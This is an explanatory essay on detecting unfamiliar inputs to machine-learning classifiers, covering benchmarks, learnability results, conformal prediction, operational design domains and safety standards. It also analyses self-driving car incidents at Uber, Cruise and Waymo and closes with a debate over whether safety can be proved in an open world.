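Researchers test detectors on "far" unknowns, which look very different from the training classes, and "near" ones, which resemble them. Two measures are common. The false-positive rate is the share of unknown inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

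*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detectors on classifiers for ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows false-positive rates for EVA02-L, the most accurate of these classifiers, using the best detector for each set of unknown images. The labels "far" and "near" follow OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, as *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes it.

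| Unknown images | Type | Share wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | far | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8% |
| Textures | far | 21.2% |
| NINCO | near | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | close look-alikes | 65.0% |

The order is not perfect, since Textures is supposedly far but is harder than NINCO. One reason may be that some older test sets, including Textures, contain images that show one of the 1,000 classes. Correctly accepting such an image lowers a detector's score.

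Rozumnyi and colleagues took their test images from ImageNet itself. Other researchers had rechecked its 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any class. Rozumnyi's team found that 655 of these clearly show something outside the list, such as a Denison barb, a small fish labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet. Since these pictures had already fooled human labellers, 65% is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate. But look-alikes would also be the hardest unknowns for a driver or a doctor to notice.

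The figures in the table are optimistic in one respect, because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results, and it was a different one for the plants than for the look-alikes. A developer who doesn't know which unknowns will turn up can't choose this way, and a detector that does well in one field can fail in another. *A simple fix to Mahalanobis distance for improving near-OOD detection* introduced a "relative" version of the Mahalanobis distance, and improved variants of it were among the best on the look-alikes. But in one of the medical imaging tests in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), the relative version scored 99.99 out of 100 on far inputs and only 46.55 on near ones, where the ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 92.69. These scores come from a measure based on precision and recall.

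Detection can also fail in almost every setting. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that did not learn from labelled unknowns had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance across 264 settings. This is much worse than the results on photographs would suggest.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms if unknown objects are rare. Suppose a car meets 10,000 objects, of which 100 are of unknown kinds. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar objects raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. If the detector wrongly accepts 65% of the unknown objects, it catches 35, so about one alarm in 15 is real. If it wrongly accepts 1.2%, the rate for plants, it catches 99, and one alarm in six is real.

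### Large pretrained models

Many recent classifiers start from a network already trained on a huge collection of images, which helps somewhat. On the look-alikes, the lowest false-positive rate was 80.2% for ResNet50, an older network trained only on ImageNet-1k, and 64.4% for DINOv3-7B, which was first trained without labels on well over a billion images.

Pretraining also makes "unknown" ambiguous. EVA02-L learned from ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes, before developers fitted it to the 1,000. Some benchmarks also take their unknown images from ImageNet-21k, so the network may have already learned to recognise a class that is missing from the classifier's final list. Good results on such images may not carry over to objects that are new to the network.

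Vision-language models such as CLIP let users change the list of answers without further training. These models convert images and text into vectors that can be compared, so a user can make a classifier by typing in class names, and the model compares a picture with each name. Adding "horse" takes a few seconds, but a model with only "car" and "pedestrian" on its list still has to divide the probability between those two, even when the picture shows a horse.

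One method, called NegLabel, adds many names of things outside the list. If *A* is the picture's total similarity to the listed names and *B* its total similarity to the extra ones, the familiarity score is

$$s = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

Suppose a picture of a horse has an exponentiated similarity of 20 to "pedestrian" and 1 to "car". Softmax over these two labels would give "pedestrian" a probability of 20/21, or about 0.95. If the extra names include "horse", with an exponentiated similarity of 200, the detector's score, which is the two original labels' share of the total, is 21/221, or about 0.1, and the detector rejects the picture.

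The choice of extra names matters a great deal. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists with eight vision-language models on the look-alikes.

| Extra names | Average share wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven other detectors) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the listed classes | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 near relatives of the classes, from a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the unknown objects | 13.8% |

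The detector in the last row couldn't be used in practice, because nobody would have those names beforehand, but it shows that the models can mostly tell the look-alikes apart when given the right names. Better vocabularies haven't removed the difference between near and far unknowns either. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) wrongly accepts 18% of the Textures images but 61% of NINCO.

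### When detection cannot be learned

Fang and colleagues, who extended their 2022 conference paper, proved that no algorithm can detect every kind of unknown input without further assumptions. In their setting, an algorithm learns only from familiar examples and is then given a mixture of familiar and unknown inputs. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as one likes to the best rule available to it. The algorithm must do so for every combination of familiar and unknown inputs in a permitted family, whatever share of the mixture is unknown.

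If the family includes every possible combination, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where the algorithm has no choice between accepting and rejecting. This is because known and unknown classes can overlap. Suppose a shop-window mannequin and a pedestrian can produce identical images. The best rule accepts these images on a street where 1 in 100 of them shows a mannequin, but rejects them on a street where 99 in 100 do. The training data contain only pedestrians and can be the same for both streets, so no algorithm can choose correctly for both.

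Detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and unknown inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

- The available rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way.
- For every input, at least one available rule rejects it.
- There is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

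Ordinary classification is normally learnable if the VC dimension is finite, as it usually is for neural networks of a fixed size. That isn't enough here because any finite set of pedestrian pictures leaves gaps. A gap could contain more pedestrians or something unknown, and the training pictures are compatible with either.

Fang and colleagues show that, for standard networks that are large enough, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits. The result is therefore of little practical help to a developer with a million pictures.

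A more useful positive result assumes that every unknown input is at least some minimum distance τ from all familiar ones. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) describe a cautious rule that accepts any input closer than τ to a training example, since no unknown can be there, and rejects everything else. The rule never accepts an unknown, and it wrongly rejects familiar inputs less often as the examples fill the familiar region. If that region has a known maximum size, one can say in advance how many examples are enough. Otherwise the rule still succeeds eventually, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will take. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for cases where familiar and unknown inputs don't overlap and the probability of familiar or unknown inputs varies smoothly from place to place.

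These theorems fit the benchmarks fairly well, since detectors do best on far unknowns. Fang and colleagues call the theory of near unknowns an open question and advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. But the minimum distance is itself an assumption about things nobody has listed. A developer can measure the distance from pedestrians to horses, but not to an object she hasn't thought of.

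### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can be added to any classifier. It replaces the single answer with a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. This guarantee may seem to cover unexpected cases.

A developer takes 99 labelled examples that she didn't use for training. For each one, she subtracts the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label from 1, so a high result means a poor prediction. She sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 0.3. For a new image, she includes every label with a probability of at least 0.7, which is 1 minus 0.3.

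The proof assumes only that the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If there are no ties, the result for the new image's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct label if that result is among the first 90, which has probability 90/100. This holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad one produces larger sets.

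If the developer collected her 99 examples in a city and the car drives past a farm, the examples and the new image are no longer exchangeable. The classifier gives the horse a probability of 0.95 for "pedestrian", so its set contains only that label and looks as precise as any other. Every set for an unlisted object is wrong, because none of the available labels is correct. If a tenth of the objects near the farm are of unlisted kinds, and the method covers the rest exactly 90% of the time, the overall coverage rate falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

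The guarantee is also an average over all objects, so a method that always covers cars but covers only half the pedestrians can still reach 90% if four fifths of the objects are cars.

Manchingal and colleagues argue that conformal prediction mainly captures chance and does little to represent missing knowledge. They prefer methods that output a range or a set of probability distributions, much like belief functions. Their version of the network that called a pug a swing was still wrong, but it gave its answer, "Arctic fox", a probability of only 33%. This lower confidence is an improvement for inputs whose class is on the list. But if every distribution in the set assigns all its probability to the listed classes, any unlisted class gets a probability of zero.

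### Has the list only become longer?

A detector tuned on chosen "unknowns" arguably just has a longer list. This is true of NegLabel, which stores the additional names. In the table above, the error fell from 58.6% to 13.8% when the names were correct, which gives a measure of what the stored names lack.

It is less clear for outlier exposure, in which developers train a classifier on a collection of unrelated images as well as the usual examples. The method minimises

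$$\text{error on familiar examples} + \lambda \times \text{distance from equal probabilities on outliers}$$

where λ sets the weight of the second part. If the outliers include cows, the classifier learns to give a cow 0.5 for "car" and 0.5 for "pedestrian". According to Zhu and colleagues, the inventors of the method found that it also helped with kinds of outlier absent from training. Hein and colleagues went further and used artificial noise instead of photographs. Their classifiers became less confident about the noise, and also about real images from unrelated collections. So the classifiers learned something more general than a list, though Zhu and colleagues still warn that no collection of outliers can cover everything. They also report that outlier exposure often makes it harder to notice when the classifier has confused two of its known classes.

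Distance methods describe only the familiar inputs, so they don't need a list of example unknowns. But developers can reintroduce such a list if they compare twenty detectors on a benchmark and keep the best one, which may only suit the unknowns in that benchmark. A fairer test is to choose the detector and threshold using one group of unknowns, then measure performance on kinds that nobody on the team had looked at. This still estimates performance only on unknowns that someone was able to collect.

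Another approach lets the detector change during use. *OODD* (2025) keeps a dictionary that it updates as new inputs arrive. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, it reached an AUROC of 0.936 on far unknowns, against 0.824 for the nearest-neighbour method. Its advantage was much smaller on near unknowns. The detector still relies on a list, but the list no longer depends entirely on what the developers thought of beforehand. The first example of a new kind of input must still arrive, whether or not the detector catches it, before it can help with the second.

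### After the alarm

If a car's classifier rejects the label "pedestrian" for a horse, the car still needs a rule for how to respond. Zhu and colleagues describe a car that meets a deer or a hole in the road, neither of which is among its classes. If the confidence score falls below a threshold, the system raises an alarm, and the car takes "a predefined safety action" such as slowing down or stopping.

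The detector only raises the alarm, so engineers have to choose an action that suits unidentified objects. Braking is sensible for a deer but not for a plastic bag on a busy motorway. The action also has to be tolerable when the alarm is false. With the usual threshold, a car that braked hard at every alarm would do so for one in 20 ordinary objects. Lowering the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the car would miss more unknown objects.

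Open-world machine learning aims to learn from unknown inputs as well as reject them. In the cycle that Zhu and colleagues describe, a system first rejects unknown inputs and stores them. It then groups similar ones into new classes, one of which might be pictures of horses. Once a group is large enough, the system adds it to the classifier without retraining the whole network. This last step is difficult because networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Wang (2025) notes in *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions* that methods for the whole cycle often work in practice but lack formal guarantees of stability or safety.

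Grouping horses together also doesn't reveal that they may bolt when a car sounds its horn. Someone has to add that knowledge, or the system has to learn it from encounters that could go badly. A car that learns a new class in service has changed its own software, so its earlier test miles are weaker evidence of its safety, as after any other update.

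## Operating limits for automated vehicles, and events outside them

Developers can restrict where and when an automated car drives instead of preparing it for every horse, snowbank and mountain pass. The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated system is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its developers designed it to work. For example, a company might allow its cars to drive only on the mapped streets of one desert city, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not in snow or heavy rain. Like the strainer on the pump's intake, these limits make the surroundings fit the model better without changing the model.

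Driverless taxis depend on such limits. Waymo describes its cars as "Level 4" on a scale set by SAE, an engineering association. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 system does all the driving and handles its own failures, but only in restricted areas or conditions. Regulators also use operating limits to decide which test miles are relevant. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* describes draft rules that would require at least 500,000 autonomous test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" of a driverless truck. By the rule of three, if a particular event never occurred in 500,000 miles, that would show only that it happens less than about once in 167,000 miles.

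An ODD is a list that people can read as open or closed. Suppose the desert company's list doesn't mention hail. If the cars may drive in anything the list doesn't exclude, they will drive in hail, even though nobody has tested them in it. If they may drive only in conditions the list explicitly allows, hail will stop them, but so will anything else nobody thought to list, such as a brass band in the street. Developers therefore have to exclude broad categories and rely on the car to handle most of what happens on a street.

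The limits can fail when the car leaves its operational design domain without detecting it. A boundary on a map is easy to enforce, since the car can compare its position with the map. A limit on flooding or roadworks is much harder to enforce, because the car has to recognise these with the same sensors and software that the developers didn't trust to handle them.

The car can also encounter unexpected events while it is within its limits. If a horse gets loose in the desert city on a dry afternoon, every stated condition still holds. A smaller ODD makes such events rarer but also makes the taxi less useful.

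### Known and unknown scenarios in SOTIF

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022), known as SOTIF (short for "safety of the intended functionality"), deals with harm from a car that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. For example, low sun might dazzle a camera, or a specification might omit horses. The low sun is a "triggering condition", the standard's term for a circumstance that starts a chain of events leading to hazardous behaviour. Faults such as a broken wire fall under another standard, ISO 26262.

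SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The examples here are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian uses a crossing in daylight | Area 2: low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a man in a dinosaur costume waits at the kerb | Area 3: a loose horse walks into the road |

Only someone outside the development team could fill in the bottom row, because any scenario the developers write down belongs in the top row.

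The developers first describe what the car should do and where. They list hazardous behaviours, such as braking hard for no reason, and look for conditions that could trigger them. They then improve the car or restrict its ODD, and test it on the known scenarios. To find unknown ones, they drive on real roads and vary conditions in simulation, and they keep looking after release. Finding the horse problem moves it from area 3 to area 2, so a successful search adds to the list of known hazards. The problem moves to area 1 only when the car handles horses safely or no longer drives where there are horses.

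Diagrams of SOTIF show area 3 shrinking, but nobody can measure it by counting scenarios. Developers argue instead that hazardous behaviour is rare enough, whatever triggers it. An annex to the standard works backwards from the harm. Let *A* be the acceptable rate of a harm, such as serious injuries per hour of driving. A hazardous behaviour leads to that harm only if someone is exposed to it (probability *P*_E), nobody manages to avoid the collision (*P*_C), and the collision is severe enough (*P*_S). The acceptable rate of the behaviour is then

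$$R = \frac{A}{P_E \times P_C \times P_S}$$

Suppose people would accept one serious injury per 100 million hours from needless hard braking. If each of the three probabilities is 1 in 10, the car may brake hard needlessly once per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, testers need 300,000 hours without needless hard braking to support the claim that the car meets this limit. Testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million hours without a serious injury.

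This argument covers unlisted triggers, because a needless stop counts whether a shadow or a plastic bag caused it. But it still depends on a complete list of hazardous behaviours. A developer who has never thought of a car driving off with a person underneath it has no target for that behaviour and may not look for it. The three probabilities also come from ordinary traffic and could be quite wrong for the strange situations where unknown triggers occur.

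Two other documents deal with unknowns more through the safety case and the data. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case and leaves the choice of design and tests to the developer. It lists many things to consider, and the developer has to address many of them or explain why they don't apply. The developer must also define the ODD and argue that a car that leaves it will stay acceptably safe.

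UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators to catch problems missing from those lists. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the claim is that the cars stop for school buses, the developer counts how often they don't. Too many violations show that the claim is false, even if nobody yet knows why. As with SOTIF's hazardous behaviours, this detects problems with unlisted causes as long as somebody has listed the claim.

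ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to the learned parts of a road vehicle. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard. Developers are expected to describe the inputs a learned component should handle, look for gaps in the training and test data, and keep monitoring the component in use. The specification also discusses protections such as detectors for unfamiliar inputs. All of these documents require a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument can be wrong, and none of the documents claims that a developer can find every hazard.

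### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lights. The car was on a mapped test route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, and its software did not allow automated driving outside the mapped area. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

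The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed in the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
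| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it had no record of her walking across the road. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, it assumed that she was travelling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

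The classifier was open in one respect, since it could label an unknown object "other". But the prediction software made the dangerous assumption that every "other" object was stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software never classified this woman as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's technical description, however, it could have predicted that she would cross if it had continuously classified her as one, even though it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crossings.

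The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because of false alarms, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After the delay, the car would brake at up to 7 metres per second squared if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

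A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows how the delay affected the crash. The car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so without the delay the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly than the recorded 39 mph.

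The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and for about five of the last six seconds. Uber had made her the main protection in situations the software couldn't handle, but had not done enough to counter people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

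A person crossing a road away from a crossing is an ordinary event that any pedestrian safety expert would have listed, but the part of the design that predicted movement did not include it. The crash also depended on the planned emergency response, which was designed to keep the car from reacting to false alarms and relied on a distracted operator to handle a real emergency. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact. Both changes would also help with kinds of object that nobody has listed.

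### Pulling over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise and published its findings in January 2024. It found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car, for which the planned response was to move out of traffic. A side camera showed her legs, but the software did not keep tracking them as part of a person. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that some sort of collision had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

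Pedestrians often cross against the light, and human drivers sometimes hit them. It is harder to foresee that a collision in the next lane will throw a pedestrian in front of the car, and even a good driver might not have avoided the first impact. But the car had already stopped when Cruise's planned safe response made it move again and drag her, much as locked thrust reversers kept an aircraft from stopping on a wet runway.

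Pulling over was still a reasonable general rule. A robotaxi that stays in its lane after a scrape can block an ambulance, and San Francisco officials had complained about stationary robotaxis. The designers needed the car to detect when it should move after a collision and when it must not. If it couldn't rule out that someone was underneath, staying put would have been safer. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay put in similar cases.

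In that recall, Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, and could easily have driven another 5 million without a second such crash. Waymo now drives 50 million miles a quarter, so it would encounter an event that rare between 2 and 20 times a year. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October and also accused it of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

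### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for such buses but drove on too soon. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator.

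Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This feature did not cause the problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then calculated that they were blocking the school bus and moved out of its way. Waymo had planned for cars both to stop for school buses and to let them through, and both rules were sensible, but the update made them conflict, and these cars moved when they should have stayed stopped.

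Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars in November and reported no collisions from the fault, though it knew of 12 traffic citations. This is roughly how UL 4600's indicators should work, since an increase in violations led the engineers to a cause they hadn't anticipated.

Violations continued after the repair. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB also found that five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped.

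Here the planned safe response was to ask a person, who gave the wrong answer. The car had stopped correctly and would have stayed stopped if the person had answered differently. In November 2026 the regulator began reviewing whether the 2025 repair had worked, because most of the recorded violations came after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

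### Floods, cones and a hidden police officer

Waymo's next recall was for deep water, a listed hazard that its cars detected but did not respond to adequately. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

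As an immediate remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD by changing the cars' maps and adding weather controls to keep them away from faster roads when flooding was likely. This restriction can work without better flood detection, but it depends on predicting which roads will flood and when. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

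Roadworks proved harder to exclude. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to identify closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says in the NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard. The company stopped its freeway service, updated the software in June and began to resume service on 25 June.

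*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about Waymo's recall filing, reports that cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, with eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo tightened the cars' operating limits to keep them away from closures, but three days later three more cars drove into a marked construction zone. The operating limits in effect excluded closed lanes, but the cars did not recognise that they were outside those limits.

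On the same day, 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a "traffic break", patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody overtakes. The software's list of events may well not have included traffic breaks. Hogan had never heard of them when he first encountered one, but he had a general idea of what police lights mean, so he slowed down and stayed behind.

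On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a full remedy for that problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

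The other recall followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on and collided with another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports Waymo's finding that the software had not reliably kept the instruction in force while the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had similarly lost track of a pedestrian's movement when it reclassified her. In both cases the car discarded information it needed, and a longer list of objects would not have helped.

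In SOTIF's terms, closed lanes were in area 2 by April at the latest. The June update should have moved them to area 1, but the autumn cases show that the cars still handled some closed lanes badly, months after the hazard became known.

### Edge cases and remote assistants

Companies often call such events "edge cases", meaning they are rare. Koopman objects to this usage in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* because how rare an event seems to people doesn't matter for a learned system. Koopman instead defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or too scarce in it. By this definition, a winter coat is an edge case for a car trained only on summer data.

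Some edge cases are extreme, such as a frozen road for a car trained only on dry and wet ones. Others lie between familiar conditions, such as a road damp after rain, which the system might arbitrarily treat as dry or wet. Koopman's most difficult examples contain only familiar objects. If a person rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign, so a list of objects doesn't distinguish them.

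An ODD can't easily exclude such combinations, since each part is common on permitted roads. Koopman thinks there are too many to collect, for the same reasons he gives in his heavy-tail argument. He also thinks it will easily take a decade to train the cars enough that they don't need human help, if that is possible. Finding an edge case doesn't guarantee that it can be fixed, either. He cites a news report about a school district that tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses, without success.

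He also claims that any mistake a car makes is by definition an edge case, unless equipment is defective. That definition is too broad. Waymo's first school-bus recall came from a change in prediction software that made an old rule conflict with another. Calling this a lack of training data would lead engineers to collect more pictures of buses, when they also need to check which rule takes priority.

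Koopman points out that robotaxi companies already use people to handle what the software can't. He sees nothing wrong with this if it is done safely, but rejects the idea that remote assistants merely give optional advice. He sets four conditions for the arrangement to work:

- The car has to detect that it needs help.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
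- The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve it.
- The company has to keep the assistant's own dangerous mistakes rare.

The flooded car in San Antonio seems to have failed the first condition, since it detected the water and drove in anyway. The assistant who answered "No" in Austin failed the fourth, and perhaps the second if the video was hard to interpret. The Austin car could not easily correct that mistake, because it had asked about the thing it was unsure of.

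A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 tested the third. Robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Waymo said at the time that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and had driven past dark lights more than 7,000 times that day. But the cars sometimes sent a person a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), from a news aggregator, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that an emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes.

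Waymo had planned a workable response to a dark traffic light, but the response included a check by a person, which made it dangerous when many lights failed together. This was a common-cause failure, because the same power cut made cars across the fleet need help and left no helpers free. One car can safely wait at a junction for an answer, but it is dangerous for dozens of waiting cars to block a fire engine. Koopman recommends that companies plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes, before they experience one.

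He also traces every robotaxi incident in the news to one of the four conditions. This explanation fits floods and power cuts, where a car can wait, but not sudden events. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). The regulator opened an investigation. No remote assistant could have helped in the second or two available. Children near a school are also a listed hazard, so the crash should be judged by whether the car was driving slowly enough for a street with double-parked cars at drop-off time.

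### Crashes that haven't happened

In its defence, Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). When it announced the school-bus recall, it also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Bloomberg, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). These are the company's own figures, but the insurers' study described earlier also found far fewer crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per mile fell.

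This is strong evidence about the total risk on the streets where the cars drove. A dozen strange incidents don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses and drive into floods.

However, crash rates don't show whether the freeway ban was justified. Waymo's own comparison excludes freeways and counts crashes, but the cars that drove into closed lanes hit nobody. The recall filings describe 13 of these incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn. By the rule of three, 24 incidents without an injury show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 12% of such incidents injure someone.

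The autumn entries happened over 40 days. At its usual pace, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in that time, mostly on other roads, which works out to one entry every 2 million miles. If one entry in 1,000 killed a road worker, the added death rate would be about 5% of the human rate, and if one in 100 did, it would be nearly half. The record so far is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth, and the risk would fall mainly on road workers. California's regulator has said that the cars may return to the freeways once Waymo shows that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

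## Whether safety can be proved in an open world

Waymo's crash record could not show how dangerous its cars are to road workers, because the worst events happen too rarely to give a reliable rate. A mathematical proof doesn't depend on observing such events. Engineers describe a car and its surroundings with equations, then prove that no collision can happen at any combination of speeds and distances the equations allow. In 2024, Thomas Dietterich and David Manheim, who researches risks from AI, argued online about how much such a proof could establish for self-driving cars.

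Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write the safety requirement for an automatic emergency brake as

$$EB(S) \subseteq S$$

where *S* is the set of "known" safe states. The formula means that braking from any state in *S* always leads to another state in *S*. Engineers may well be able to prove this for a given *S*. But Rueß and Burton also point out that a self-driving car works in an "open context", which nobody can describe fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. The proof doesn't apply to a car that starts from a state missing from *S*.

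### Dietterich's argument

Dietterich's case against proving safety has three premises:

1. A car can act safely only if its perception system is correctly uncertain about new kinds of input.
2. This requires a representation, such as the features a network computes from an image, in which new inputs differ from familiar ones.
3. Nobody can guarantee that a representation does this.

He concludes that nobody can prove safety in an open world. Prediction adds to the difficulty, because a car has to anticipate how toddlers, kangaroos and people on types of scooter not yet on sale will move.

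However, safe control doesn't always need correct estimates of uncertainty. A dead man's switch stops a train without estimating what has happened to the driver. To be safe, a car only has to avoid underestimating danger. It could do this by treating everything as dangerous, but then it would hardly move. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, note that the only way for a car to avoid ever being boxed in by other traffic is to stay in the parking lot. Dietterich's premise is therefore right about cars that have to travel.

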